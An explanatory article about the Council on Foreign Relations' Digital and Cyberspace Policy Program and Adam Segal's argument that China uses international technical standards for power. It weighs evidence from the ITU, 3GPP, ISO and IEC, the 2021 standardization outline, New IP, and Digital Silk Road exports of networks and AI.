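# The Council on Foreign Relations' Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program on China and international technical standards

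## The program, and how international technical standards are made

The Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program is a research program at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank and membership organisation that also publishes the magazine *Foreign Affairs*. Its fellows work on cyber threats to infrastructure, the fragmentation of the internet, the governance of artificial intelligence and the dealings between governments and technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program* page. Adam Segal, a specialist in Chinese policy and technology, directs it. He held the post in March 2020 and still held it on 2 December 2026, when he was the guest on a podcast episode, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are Tech Outages a Warning of an AI Pearl Harbor?*

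Segal argues that China is using technical standards to gain market power, political influence and intelligence advantages, and that Washington should respond. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together, or meet a common level of safety or quality. Examples include the dimensions of cargo containers and the Wi-Fi protocol that lets the same laptop connect in Japan and the United States. Many others share Segal's concern. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), another think tank, described a "master narrative" that had taken hold in Washington over four years, in which China is taking over the standards bodies in a quest for technological domination. Carnegie concluded that parts of the narrative ring true.

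Segal made his case mainly in two texts. The first is his written testimony from March 2020 for the hearing *A 'China Model?'* (2020), held by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The second is *Confronting Reality in Cyberspace*, a 2022 CFR task force report. Segal was project director for that report and an earlier one on internet policy, *Defending an Open, Global, Secure, and Resilient Internet*, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Adam Segal* page. CFR takes no positions on policy, so the views in all these texts belong to the people who signed them. It sponsors task force reports, but an independent group writes each one by consensus and is responsible for its content.

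The program also has a blog, Net Politics, which Segal launched in October 2014. Its guest authors do not always agree with him. Naomi Wilson, then at the Information Technology Industry Council, a technology trade association, used it to mock the alarm over Chinese standards plans. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission had put Wilson and Segal on the same panel in 2020.

Some CFR writing on related subjects comes from outside the program. *China's Digital Silk Road*, by Joshua Kurlantzick, a fellow for Southeast and South Asia, covers Chinese-backed digital infrastructure abroad. *Belt and Router*, by Patrick and Feng, covers the same subject and came from CFR's program on international institutions.

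### From proposal to published standard

Most standards begin when a company or a national delegation brings a technical problem to a standards body, an organisation in which companies, experts or governments negotiate and publish standards. If the members accept the proposal, a working group of engineers takes it up. Participants submit technical documents called contributions, such as a proposed solution, a correction to someone else's, or just a comment. The group argues over them, often for years, until a draft faces no sustained opposition. This is roughly what people in the field mean by consensus, which does not require unanimity. The members then approve the text, the body publishes it, and companies choose whether to build to it.

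The standards bodies differ in who counts as a member, and in what happens when consensus fails.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency for telecommunications, and its members are states. Companies can join as sector members, submit contributions and take part in study groups, but governments make the final decision on texts with regulatory or policy consequences and elect the leadership. The internet's working protocols came from the Internet Engineering Task Force, a voluntary body of technologists, as Brookings' *The most important election you never heard of* points out. For 5G, the ITU set performance requirements and others wrote the specifications that meet them. The German Marshall Fund's *What Is at Stake in the Upcoming ITU Secretary General Election* overstates the agency's reach when it credits the ITU's standards arm with setting international standards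 for internet connectivity and 5G.

Those others work in the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP), which Greenbaum (2018) describes as an umbrella group that also shaped the earlier generations of mobile technology. It brings together regional standards organisations from Europe, North America and Asia. A company that joins one of these organisations can send engineers to 3GPP meetings. If they cannot reach consensus, they can vote, and a proposal needs 71 percent of the votes cast to pass. The regional partners then publish the finished specifications as their own standards. *Mapping the International 5G Standards Landscape* (2021), from ITIF, a Washington think tank on technology policy, judged that the 5G bodies appeared to be working well but warned policymakers to stay on guard against Chinese attempts to manipulate them.

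The members of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are national standards bodies, one per country. Individual experts write the drafts, but the national bodies vote on them. A draft passes if two-thirds of the members taking part in the committee approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Each committee also has one national member that handles its administration, a job called the secretariat.

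A government that wants the ITU to adopt a text has to win over other governments. At ISO, it needs the support of other countries' standards bodies. At 3GPP, companies do the persuading, and they need engineers good enough to convince their competitors. Chinese success in one of these organizations is therefore weak evidence of success in the others.

### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

Much of Wilson's argument for calm in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination* is that nobody has to use an international standard. Wilson writes that such standards are "not required rules, laws, or even norms", and that companies pick whichever suits their products. That is correct when a standard is published, but three things can change it later.

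The most obvious reason companies follow voluntary standards is interoperability. A phone maker can ignore the 5G specifications, but its phones will not connect to a 5G network. Once enough buyers and suppliers have settled on a standard, a company that does not follow it can lose the market.

Sheehan, Blumenthal and Nelson (2021) note in *Three Takeaways From China's New Standards Strategy* that companies often push for their own patented technology in standards bodies. Suppose a company holds the patent on a method for correcting transmission errors and persuades the working group to write that method into the specification. The patent becomes a standard-essential patent, because nobody can build a compliant device without using it, and every other manufacturer needs a licence. Standards bodies usually ask patent holders to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.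 This limits what the company can charge, but it still collects royalties from its rivals on each device. It also has a head start, because its engineers already know how to build the technology.

Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a government that writes a technical regulation should base it on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. A regulation that follows the international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A voluntary standard negotiated by engineers can therefore become part of mandatory rules in many countries at once. Poorer countries may rely on such standards the most. In *The Problem With the United Nations Setting Tech Standards*, another Net Politics guest post, Lazanski warned that an ITU standards conference would affect how developing countries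 in particular regulate new technology. China accepted the trade agreement when it joined the World Trade Organization, and the United States had long urged it to take part in international standard-setting.

But all of this depends on people using the standard. A patent in a specification that no manufacturer implements earns nothing, and regulators have little reason to copy a text that industry has not adopted. Wilson's point holds in this narrower form, so the number of Chinese proposals, or even of published standards with Chinese authors, does not measure power over a market.

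In 2018, Greenbaum raised a related objection to a letter in which the US committee that screens foreign investment warned of Chinese dominance of standard-setting. Greenbaum replied that the committee had explained neither how the existing processes could come under Chinese influence nor how anyone would use that power to harm national security. Anyone who makes Segal's argument has to explain both.

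### State, national body, industry

In his testimony, Segal contrasts how China, European countries and the United States organise standards work at home. The state directs it in China, while European countries work through national standards bodies. The United States has more than 600 standards organisations, most of them run by industry, and no US official can tell them what to propose abroad.

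The Chinese system is more complicated than "state-directed" suggests. It has five kinds of standard: national, sectoral, local, association and enterprise. Association standards are the newest. Reforms that began in 2014 allowed organisations outside the government to write them, and Sheehan and colleagues consider them close to the voluntary, industry-led standards of the West. They see a practical reason for the change, since no government employs enough engineers to write all the standards a modern economy needs. They add that the change came while the party was tightening its control over technology companies, and they interpret industry's larger role as a way to strengthen a state-centred system.

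In most countries standards exist to make products compatible and comparable, but Chinese officials also use them to force factories to improve, by setting requirements that many producers cannot yet meet. One official told the scholar Tim Rühlig that this was "a national requirement and not a matter of company decisions". Sheehan and colleagues think the method could backfire, because an early standard in a fast-moving field can lock producers into technology that soon goes out of date.

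### China Standards 2035 and the outline of 2021

US commentators often discuss Chinese standards policy under the name China Standards 2035, but the CFR program has published little that uses that name. Wilson's guest post is about China Standards 2035, while Segal's testimony covers Chinese standards policy without using the term.

The name belongs to a research project. In January 2018 the Standardization Administration of China, the government agency in charge of standards, announced that it was studying a national standards strategy, and the project formally began on 1 March. The Chinese Academy of Engineering did the main research. SESEC (2019), a European-funded office that follows Chinese standardisation, reported that more than 300 experts from research institutions had contributed, and that the team had visited over 20 provinces and talked with ISO, the IEC and the national bodies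 of the United States, Britain, Germany, France and Japan. The four research tasks covered strategic goals, the structure of the standards system, standards for "high-quality development", and the integration of military and civilian standards. The project was due to produce a report with suggestions after about two years.

Many people in Washington expected the China Standards 2035 project to produce a plan with the same title. War on the Rocks' *The Measure of a Country* described China Standards 2035 as "an aggressive strategy" expected within the year. The mistake was understandable, because SESEC (2018), an early notice of the project, used the name for the coming strategy. But in March 2020 the Standardization Administration announced that the project's results would go into a national outline, according to JETRO's *「国家標準化発展綱要」（いわゆる「中国標準 2035」）が公表* (2021), a briefing from Japan's trade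 promotion agency. The Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, published the outline on 10 October 2021 as the National Standardization Development Outline.

The project had met fierce resistance. Sheehan and colleagues report that ministries and local standards bureaus believed it would strip them of their power to set standards. The researchers had indeed proposed to cut the five kinds of standard down to two, national and association, which would have abolished the sectoral and local standards that ministries and local governments issue. In the translation in SESEC's *Outline for National Standardization Development* (2021), sectoral and local standards remain but are subject to "reform". The military-civilian task has no counterpart in the published text.

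The outline has four numerical targets, all for 2025:

- More than half of the projects in key shared technologies and applied science should produce research on standards.
- The average time to develop a national standard should fall below 18 months, from about two years according to the state-run Global Times.
- The "conversion rate" of international standards into Chinese ones should pass 85 percent.
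- China should have more than 50 national innovation bases for technical standards.

The goals for 2035 are qualitative, and translators disagree on an important word. SESEC translates the intended system as "market-driven, government-led", while CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses "government-guided" in its translation, *National Standardization Development Outline*.

Sheehan and colleagues read the 85 percent figure as the share of China's domestic standards that should align with international ones, while SESEC describes it as the share of international standards that China converts into domestic ones. On either reading, the target concerns China's adoption of international standards. The outline sets no number for Chinese standards that should become international, or for posts that Chinese nationals should hold. Sheehan and colleagues give the figure little weight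 because officials can easily stretch what counts as "international" and as "aligned". They add that foreign governments might once have welcomed such a target, because in the 1990s and early 2000s China deliberately wrote different standards to keep foreign products out. By 2021 the same governments were more likely to suspect that China wanted the world to align with it.

Some of the outline concerns international work. It calls for cooperation on standards with Belt and Road countries, for more foreign-language versions of Chinese standards, including those for construction projects abroad, and for international standards organisations to settle in China. It also promises that foreign-owned companies can take part in developing standards within China.

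Wilson, writing before the outline appeared, predicted that the plan would be closer to "a pre-game motivational speech than a directive". The lack of numbers on international leadership fits that prediction, but other provisions fit it badly. Provincial governments must include standardisation in their performance evaluations, which gives local officials a personal reason to produce results, and the outline provides for financial support and rewards. Ministries have also kept issuing plans to carry out the outline, including one that SESEC translated as the *Implementation Plan of Standardization for New Emerging Industries (2023-2035)* (2023). Another, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *贯彻实施《国家标准化发展纲要》行动计划（2024—2025年）* (2024), is an action plan for the outline's last two target years, signed by 18 national bodies. Sheehan and colleagues expected this sort of activity to matter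 more abroad than the outline's passages on international work, because officials and companies seeking credit and subsidies would attend many more standards meetings, and some would have a motive to collude there.

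## Chinese participation in the ITU, 3GPP and ISO

In his March 2020 testimony, Segal supported the claim of growing Chinese influence with counts of delegates, posts and proposals in the standards bodies. Most of the counts that researchers have since updated have risen. It is harder to say how much influence they represent, because a delegate, a secretariat and a patent give a country very different kinds of power.

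### Delegates, proposals and elections at the ITU

Segal reported that the Chinese telecoms equipment maker Huawei had 40 to 50 delegates in an ITU study group of about 200, or roughly a fifth to a quarter of the group. A large delegation can write more documents and cover more simultaneous sessions, but it has no extra formal power when governments vote on a text, because each member state has one vote.

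He also reported that Chinese firms had submitted all 20 of the surveillance standards proposed to the ITU since 2016. The figure seems to come from a Financial Times article of December 2019. Seaman (2020), in *China and Technical Standardization*, cites the same article and names ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom among the companies active there on facial recognition and video monitoring. No one else proposed surveillance standards at the ITU in that period, but Western companies could have been working on the same technology in other bodies or selling it without any international standard. The figure is therefore good evidence that Chinese firms saw an opening at the ITU, but not that they beat competitors there.

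*China's rise as a standards power*, a study by the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, reports that Chinese companies submitted 830 technical specifications for wired communications to the ITU in 2019, more than Japan, the United States and South Korea combined.

Segal repeated Seaman's finding that no ITU study group had a Chinese chair, only vice-chairs from organisations such as Huawei, ZTE and Alibaba. This made China look weaker than it was, as both seem to have missed Noah Luo of Huawei, who had chaired the multimedia study group since 2017. That group's work includes standards for video surveillance.

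Zhao Houlin of China was the ITU's Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022 and, according to Clingendael, spoke up for Huawei while at the agency. In 2022 the member states elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin of the United States to succeed him, with 139 votes, as the ITU's *选举* page records. She ran unopposed for a second term at the ITU's four-yearly conference in November 2026 and won 164 of the 173 votes cast, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*.

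The other four elected management posts went to Adel Darwish of Bahrain (deputy), Seizo Onoe of Japan (standardisation), Eric Fournier of France (radiocommunication) and Nele Leosk of Estonia (development). China holds none of the five, but it kept its seat on the 48-member Council, which controls the budget between conferences. The Chinese candidate, Cheng Jianjun, won another term on the Radio Regulations Board, whose 12 experts interpret the treaty rules on radio frequencies and help settle disputes over interference. Cheng is due to chair the board in 2027, according to *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

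Alexander (2026), in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, concludes that democracies control the ITU's leadership and that open battles over internet governance appear to be fading. Alexander is a former US official who managed the end of the government's formal oversight of the internet's naming system, so this assessment comes from one side of those battles. It may also be premature, because CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* notes that the closing announcement of the same conference left questions about the ITU's role in internet governance unresolved.

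The elections are a poor guide to individual standards, because the Secretary-General and the directors run the agency's staff, while its members write the proposals. Huawei can send 50 engineers to a study group under Bogdan-Martin, as it could under Zhao.

### Committees and secretariats at ISO and the IEC

Segal's figures of 79 ISO secretariats and 10 IEC secretariats also come from Seaman and describe 2019. A secretariat gives a country some control over a committee's agenda and timetable, so people in the field take it more seriously than attendance. But China ran only 62 of the 79 alone. It shared the other 17 with another country, under an ISO arrangement that lets newer members learn the job from older ones. China also had trouble finding qualified people to chair the committees, and more than a quarter of those it administered had a chair who was not Chinese.

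Segal made a small error in using this source. He ranked China third in participation at the IEC, but Seaman ranked it third at ISO and second at the IEC.

China has since moved up. By November 2021 it was taking part in 732 ISO committees and subcommittees, more than any other country, according to SESEC's *Participation in ISO*. Clingendael's figures for March 2025 are higher again:

| Country | ISO committees it takes part in | ISO secretariats |
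|---|---|---|
| China | 778 | 90 |
| Germany | 721 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 702 | 76 |
| Japan | 665 | 84 |
| France | 651 | 82 |
| United States | 562 | 92 |

China ranks first in participation and third in the number of secretariats it holds, although Clingendael's text lists it as second. Its number of secretariats has grown slowly, from 79 to 90 in about six years.

Growth has been faster one level down, in the working groups where experts draft the standards. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) uses two decades of annual reports and archived web pages to count secretariats together with convenorships, the posts that lead working groups. China held 21 of these ISO posts in 1998 and 373 in 2023, and it overtook Japan, France and the United Kingdom between 2019 and 2022. At most about 90 of the 373 can have been secretariats, so roughly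 three-quarters must have been convenorships, which Segal's figure left out.

China had 15 secretariats at the IEC in 2024, the sixth most, compared with 38 for Germany and 27 for the United States. But it took part in 195 of the IEC's 216 committees and subcommittees.

Barrett also shows that China's rise is enormous relative to its own past, but that members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, still held 84 percent of ISO leadership posts in 2023 and more than 90 percent of IEC secretariats in 2024. Barrett compared leadership posts with two rough measures of innovation, patents in force and scientific articles. China's share of posts had mostly grown in line with its economy and research, while European countries had more posts than their innovation would predict. Barrett found no sign so far that anyone had captured either organisation, but thought the risk could emerge later.

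National totals may also overstate or understate Chinese influence, because a multinational's experts can join the delegations of different countries. Barrett gives the example of an imaginary American company whose experts in Los Angeles, London, Frankfurt, Singapore and Sydney each join the delegation of the country where they work. ISO's data would show five countries taking part, although one company is paying for all of it. The same could be true of a Chinese multinational.

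Leading a committee does not give a country more votes in it. China has one vote in each committee, as does every EU country that takes part. Practitioners told Clingendael that China sometimes persuades other countries to vote with it, even though the rules do not allow members to align their votes. European countries often vote differently from one another.

In 2006 China proposed that ISO adopt its national wireless security standard, WAPI, as an international standard. WAPI was designed to close security gaps in Wi-Fi, but it would also have made it easier for the state to monitor wireless networks. A technical review concluded that WAPI competed with Wi-Fi, which ISO had already adopted, so ISO could not adopt WAPI. China kept it as a national standard. According to Seaman, Chinese officials learned from this defeat that they had to get involved before a rival standard was in place.

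### Contributions and patents at 3GPP

Chinese companies turned to 3GPP after TD-SCDMA, China's own standard for third-generation mobile networks, failed. Seaman writes that the failure persuaded them to put their effort into shaping the shared international standard instead. By the time of Segal's testimony, Chinese representatives held 10 of the 57 chair and vice-chair posts at 3GPP, or 17.5 percent.

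Posts are only one measure of influence at 3GPP, and others can give very different results. *China's Belt and Road: Implications for the United States*, a 2021 report by a CFR-sponsored independent task force outside the Digital and Cyberspace Policy Program, credits Huawei with 19,473 contributions to 5G standards and Qualcomm, the American chip designer, with 1,994. It also puts Chinese firms' share of 1,450 patents essential to 5G at 10 percent and US firms' share at 46.1 percent.

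Huawei submitted 19,473 documents and Qualcomm submitted 1,994, a ratio of about 9.8 to 1. Of the 1,450 essential patents, 10 percent (145) were Chinese and US firms held 46.1 percent (about 668), or around 4.6 for every Chinese one. China's role in 5G looks much larger when measured by submissions than by essential patents, so either measure alone would be misleading.

The ratios differ partly because the first compares contributions from two companies, while the second compares patents held by all the firms of two countries. The first ratio therefore leaves out contributions from Qualcomm's rivals and partners in the United States.

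The larger reason is that minor corrections and rejected proposals add as much to the count of contributions as major technical proposals. Suppose company A submits 100 documents and the working group adopts five, all minor corrections. Company B submits ten, and the group adopts one, which describes a method B has patented. A has ten times as many contributions as B and five times as many adopted ones, but manufacturers need a licence only from B.

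Barrett reports that the Chinese state has offered some companies tax credits or subsidies based on how many proposals they submit or how many experts they send. Practitioners told Clingendael that Chinese submissions are not always of high technical quality and that their volume can slow committees down.

The patent count is closer to what matters commercially, but companies generally declare for themselves which of their patents might be essential, and the standards bodies do not check. A count also gives a patent on a basic radio technique the same weight as one on an optional feature. The specifications keep growing, so a share of 1,450 patents describes one moment in the development of 5G. Contribution counts are still informative, because a company that sends thousands of documents has engineers who know the standard in detail, and some of its proposals will succeed.

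### Two broader studies from 2021

In 2021 the Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the Future* compared countries' shares of the votes in 39 standards organisations. Overall, US members had a larger share than Chinese members. Each country has one vote in ISO and the IEC, so the US lead must come from organisations in which companies or individuals vote, many of which began in the United States.

Voting shares are therefore a useful check on counts of Chinese posts, but they also have limits. Most standards bodies work by consensus and rarely vote, so a country can have many votes and seldom use them. An overall share also depends on which organisations the researchers include, and a lead in several small industry groups would not make up for a weak position in 3GPP.

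ITIF looked only at wireless technology, comparing countries and companies by their declared patents, number of submissions, and activity and leadership at the ITU and 3GPP. It concluded that the numbers were no reason to panic. It was wary of China mostly because Chinese policy aims to dominate future industries. It also gave a warning, which applies to the United States as much as to China, that governments could lock in inferior technology, encourage unfair tactics and split standards meant to be global if they started to coordinate standards work or pick strategic priorities.

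Since 2021 China's position has strengthened most clearly at ISO, where its committee memberships have continued to rise. The number of ISO leadership posts held by Americans fell over the decade to 2023. In September 2024, according to Clingendael, the ITU approved three Chinese proposals on 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, as candidate frameworks for further study. This gives Chinese ideas official recognition, but companies still write the mobile specifications mainly in 3GPP. These developments do not overturn the two studies, but the American lead in voting shares and the reassuring 5G figures date from five years ago and need updating.

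### New IP

The proposal that caused the most alarm concerned the internet itself. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules that gives connected devices addresses and moves packets of data between them. It does not guarantee when or whether a packet will arrive, and other protocols deal with lost packets.

In September 2019 Huawei, the operators China Mobile and China Unicom, and China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology presented an idea called New IP to the ITU's advisory group on standardisation. They argued that the existing protocol would not meet the needs of future networks. They said remote surgery and holographic calls would need guaranteed delivery times. Satellites, factory machines and tiny sensors would also need to connect to one another even though their networks work differently, which might require addresses of varying length. They wanted security to be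 part of the design from the start. They asked the ITU to research the new system in its next study period and design it from the top down, but did not submit a finished protocol.

Critics worried about the choice of the ITU as much as about the technology. The Internet Engineering Task Force maintains the existing protocol, whereas governments have the final say at the ITU. In March 2020 the Financial Times reported that New IP could include a command for the network to cut off traffic to or from a particular address. Huawei denied that it had designed the technology for control. The Japan Economic Foundation later cited New IP, along with WAPI, as a case in which a technical choice could affect how much governments can watch and control.

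In a 2020 guest post for the CFR program's Net Politics blog, André Barrinha and Thomas Renard, two European scholars of cyber diplomacy, wrote about liberal values losing influence in cyberspace. They presented the New IP proposal as part of China's challenge to the open internet.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought the alarm was exaggerated, as did its founder, Milton Mueller, and the law professor Christopher Yoo in later joint work. There are good grounds for that view, because even a successful New IP would not have replaced anything until network operators and equipment makers chose to adopt it. They would have had to change or connect billions of devices that already use the existing protocol. A government also does not need a new protocol to censor the internet, since China already does so very effectively with the existing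 one.

Those who worried about New IP could reply that a standard can do harm without replacing the whole internet. A few governments could require it in their own networks, and ITU approval would make that look legitimate. This concern is reasonable, but it depends on the ITU approving the standard, which it never did.

The Internet Engineering Task Force told the ITU in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that the existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs described in the New IP proposal, and that a top-down effort to replace them would be harmful. Several Western governments also objected. The proposal did not win consensus in the study groups, and the ITU's standardisation assembly, delayed by the pandemic until March 2022, did not put it on the agenda for the following years. Huawei and its partners brought back some of the ideas under other names, including "IPv6+", which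 they present as an extension of the current protocol.

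## How the Digital Silk Road may spread Chinese standards

A company can also set a standard by selling so much of its product that other companies have to make theirs compatible, even if no committee has approved it. Adobe released PDF in 1993 as its own file format. By the time ISO adopted it as an international standard in 2008, offices around the world had been exchanging PDFs for years.

Segal is concerned that Chinese firms could do something similar in developing countries through the Digital Silk Road. This is the digital part of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of financing and building infrastructure abroad. It dates from 2015 and covers telecoms networks, cables, data centres and urban surveillance systems.

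Segal made this argument to the U.S.-China commission in March 2020. A year later, Lew, Roughead and colleagues (2021) made a similar argument in *China's Belt and Road*, the report of a CFR-sponsored task force outside Segal's program. They warned that China could lock countries into Chinese technology by pushing them to adopt its equipment and preferred standards.

### Loans, first contracts and lock-in

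The process starts with low prices and easy credit. The task force put Chinese prices at 30 to 40 percent below competitors' prices. A Chinese state bank may then lend the buyer most of the money. China Exim Bank, which finances Chinese exports, covered 85 percent of the cost of the China-Pakistan fibre-optic project, an 820-kilometre cable that opened in 2018.

Suppose a European company offers to build a network for $100 million. At the discount the task force reported, a Chinese rival would charge $60 million to $70 million. With a loan like Pakistan's, the buyer would need only $9 million to $10.5 million of its own money upfront. The loan would also limit the buyer's choice of supplier. *Countering the Digital Silk Road*, a Center for a New American Security study (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025), reports that China Exim Bank typically requires at least half of the goods bought with its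 loans to come from Chinese vendors.

Other evidence makes the discount plausible for some deals. Chilukuri and Scanlon found that Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE sometimes bid at least 30 percent below Western competitors. In *AI cooperation under the shadow of China's Digital Silk Road*, an Atlantic Council brief, Thibaut (2026) puts the list prices of Chinese cloud services in Southeast Asia at 20 to 40 percent below American ones. None of these figures is an average across all contracts.

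Once the first network is running, the supplier knows the customer's officials and systems and can sell the customer more. Huawei uses its earlier telecoms contracts to offer governments cloud platforms and "smart city" systems, which combine cameras, sensors and software to manage traffic or help the police. In Ghana, China Exim Bank offered $200 million in credit for a package of 8,400 cameras, two data centres and an analytics platform. A business owner in Jakarta told Chilukuri and Scanlon that Chinese suppliers let local partners "press the easy button". Buying a similar package from the United States would mean dealing with several companies and agencies.

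Changing supplier then becomes expensive, because the customer has to move its data, retrain its staff and scrap equipment that still works. Chilukuri and Scanlon think choosing a telecoms vendor can commit a country to it for a decade or more. Many governments let their existing Huawei contracts stand even when they barred the company from new ones.

Standards spread after the equipment is installed. A city with Huawei cameras and a Huawei control room will want its next cameras to work with both. If enough cities do, other manufacturers have to support Huawei's formats, and officials may start to require those formats in tenders.

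But American companies still sell services that run on Chinese-built networks. By 2021, Huawei had built half of Africa's 3G networks and about 70 percent of its 4G networks, according to Thibaut. It also built a national data centre in Kenya with Chinese credit, yet Chilukuri and Scanlon's map of cloud projects there includes Microsoft and Oracle. In Jakarta, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei compete with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Replacing an existing network is probably much harder for a customer than choosing a different company for the next service.

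### How much money China has spent

Nobody has a reliable total for investment in the Digital Silk Road. The estimates Thibaut lists include $200 billion pledged by 2018 and $17 billion invested in completed projects between 2013 and 2019. They differ so widely because some measure pledges and others measure money spent, and because researchers disagree about which projects to include.

The Mercator Institute for China Studies, a Berlin think tank, produced the $17 billion estimate in 2019. The total includes more than $10 billion for e-commerce and mobile payments, and at least $7 billion in loans and investment for fibre-optic cables and telecoms networks. So more than half of the money went to businesses that do not build the networks that the lock-in argument is about.

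Pakistan's terms were unusual. Chilukuri and Scanlon cite a finding by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that only about 10 percent of Digital Silk Road projects between 2015 and 2022 received direct state-backed loans. They also report that China's two main policy banks cut their Belt and Road lending by 86 percent between 2016 and 2024.

Company investment, by contrast, grew 794 percent in 2022 and another 905 percent in 2023, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon. Together these figures would mean a ninetyfold increase in two years, which mostly reflects how little companies had invested in 2021.

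The Chinese state also helps its companies at home. Huawei received nearly $800 million in government grants in 2024, three times as much as in 2019. The grants were less than 1 percent of its revenue, so they cannot explain a 30 percent discount on their own. Cheap credit, tax breaks and the size of the Chinese market probably matter more.

### The Belt and Road standards agreements

China also promotes its standards through formal agreements. In December 2017, the office that coordinates the Belt and Road issued an action plan for 2018 to 2020 that called for common technical standards among the participating countries. According to Thibaut, its priorities included 5G, artificial intelligence and satellite navigation. Lew and colleagues reported that China had signed 85 standards agreements with 49 countries and regions by 2019. Thibaut reports 108 agreements with 65 partners by 2025.

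These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing what the partners promised. Thibaut describes agreements under which large projects, such as railways, receive finance only if they use Chinese standards. That would be a serious commitment, but it is unlikely to apply to all 108, because the partners include regional and other institutions as well as countries.

Many agreements on standards require much less. In 2017, for example, Britain and China agreed to mutually recognize 62 standards. This makes trade easier, but it does not oblige a British company to adopt a Chinese design. In other agreements, two standards agencies only promise to exchange information or translate each other's documents.

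A loan or construction contract can be much stricter. If it specifies Chinese engineering standards, the borrower has to build to them. Kenya's railway from Mombasa to Nairobi, which China Exim Bank largely financed, follows Chinese standards, so Kenya will need compatible trains and parts for as long as it runs the line. This is a clear case of adoption, but it concerns railways, not digital technology.

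Television offers a better test for digital standards because China has its own digital broadcasting standard, DTMB. Cuba, Laos and Cambodia adopted it. Zambia borrowed from China Exim Bank to have StarTimes, a Chinese television company, build its digital network, but the network uses the European standard, DVB-T2, which southern African governments had already chosen for the region.

### Huawei equipment and global standards

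The argument that the Digital Silk Road spreads Chinese standards is weakest for 5G, the technology that worries Washington most. Huawei's 5G networks normally follow the same 3GPP specifications as Ericsson's and Nokia's, and a Samsung phone works on all of them. A country that buys from Huawei therefore adopts the same international standard as countries that buy from the other two.

Huawei's sales figures are a poor measure of the spread of Chinese standards. In June 2019 the company said that two-thirds of the 5G networks launched outside China used its equipment, but few networks had launched by then, and many operators buy from more than one supplier. In 2025, Chilukuri and Scanlon put Huawei's share of the global telecoms equipment market at 31 percent, about twice that of Nokia or Ericsson. This figure covers more than 5G and includes China, where Huawei is especially strong, so its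 share abroad is lower.

Customers can still become dependent on Huawei, often because a standard is missing. The 3GPP specifications do not cover every connection inside a mobile network, so an operator often cannot combine one company's antennas with another's processing equipment. This is true of European suppliers too. Open RAN, which the US government has supported, would standardise these connections so that operators could mix suppliers and leave Huawei more easily. Chilukuri and Scanlon report that few operators have adopted it, partly because the systems are harder to integrate and can perform less well.

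Lew and colleagues themselves conceded that the Digital Silk Road will not inevitably promote Chinese standards. There are still some ways in which it could:

- Smart city and surveillance systems have no equivalent of 3GPP that settles how all the parts work together. A dominant supplier's own formats could become the standard there.
- Foreign sales pay for research. Huawei earned nearly $50 billion abroad in 2024 and spent $25 billion on research and development, some of which will go into its proposals for 6G.
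- Governments that receive Chinese finance may support China in the ITU. Thibaut cites research by Raess, Ren and Wagner, who found that countries receiving more of one type of Chinese official finance voted more often with China in the UN General Assembly. This is suggestive, but those were not votes on technical standards.

Chilukuri and Scanlon also describe the opposite effect, in which a standards body adopts a Chinese proposal and Chinese equipment then becomes the easiest choice for buyers, especially in countries with few engineers to adapt other equipment. That may well happen, but only if China first succeeds in the committees, so it does not show that sales abroad can replace that success.

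### How closely Beijing coordinates the projects

A deliberate campaign to spread Chinese standards would require coordination. Robert Greene and Paul Triolo, two analysts of Chinese technology policy, concluded in 2020 that Digital Silk Road projects were less coordinated than many in Washington feared. Later research mostly supports them. Thibaut notes that Chinese companies compete with one another abroad, and that Tencent and Alibaba relabelled existing investments in Southeast Asia as Digital Silk Road projects to win political support at home. *The digital Silk Road and China's influence on standard setting* also identifies private companies as the main force behind China's growing role in standards.

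At least 146 countries have signed memoranda to join the Belt and Road, but Chilukuri and Scanlon count only 16 that have done so for the Digital Silk Road, and none since 2020. They think the projects continued, but that officials and companies stopped using the label because it became a liability once the United States began to campaign against Chinese equipment. They call the Digital Silk Road "state enabled" rather than state directed, and define it as any state-supported spread of Chinese digital technology abroad. This definition includes projects that have dropped the name, but also many ordinary exports.

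Loose coordination weakens the claim that Beijing is using these projects to impose its standards. A company that wants a contract will usually build to the standard the customer asks for, as StarTimes did in Zambia. But lock-in can still happen without a plan, for example if a hundred cities separately buy the same surveillance platform because it is cheap and its formats become the standard.

### AI exports

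Chinese companies now sell AI in the same bundled way. The research organisations RAND and AidData counted 155 Chinese-financed projects that used or enabled AI in 65 low- and middle-income countries between 2000 and 2017. Thibaut gives their total value as $4.5 billion. A newer product is "AI in a box", a set of chips, models and software that customers can install in their own buildings. Huawei has developed such systems with more than a dozen Chinese AI start-ups.

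AI chips could give a supplier more control over standards than 5G equipment does. Programmers write much of the world's AI software for CUDA, the programming system of the American chipmaker Nvidia, and have to adapt that software to run on Huawei's Ascend chips. CUDA became a standard through market share, without a committee vote. If enough governments and universities bought Ascend systems, local programmers would learn Huawei's tools and write new software for them.

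That had not happened on a large scale when Chilukuri and Scanlon finished their study in October 2025. A Malaysian deputy minister had announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend processors, then retracted the statement, and the government disowned the project. Huawei was trying to sell an older Ascend chip in the Gulf and Thailand, but it kept its better chips for Chinese customers, who could not get enough advanced chips because of US export controls.

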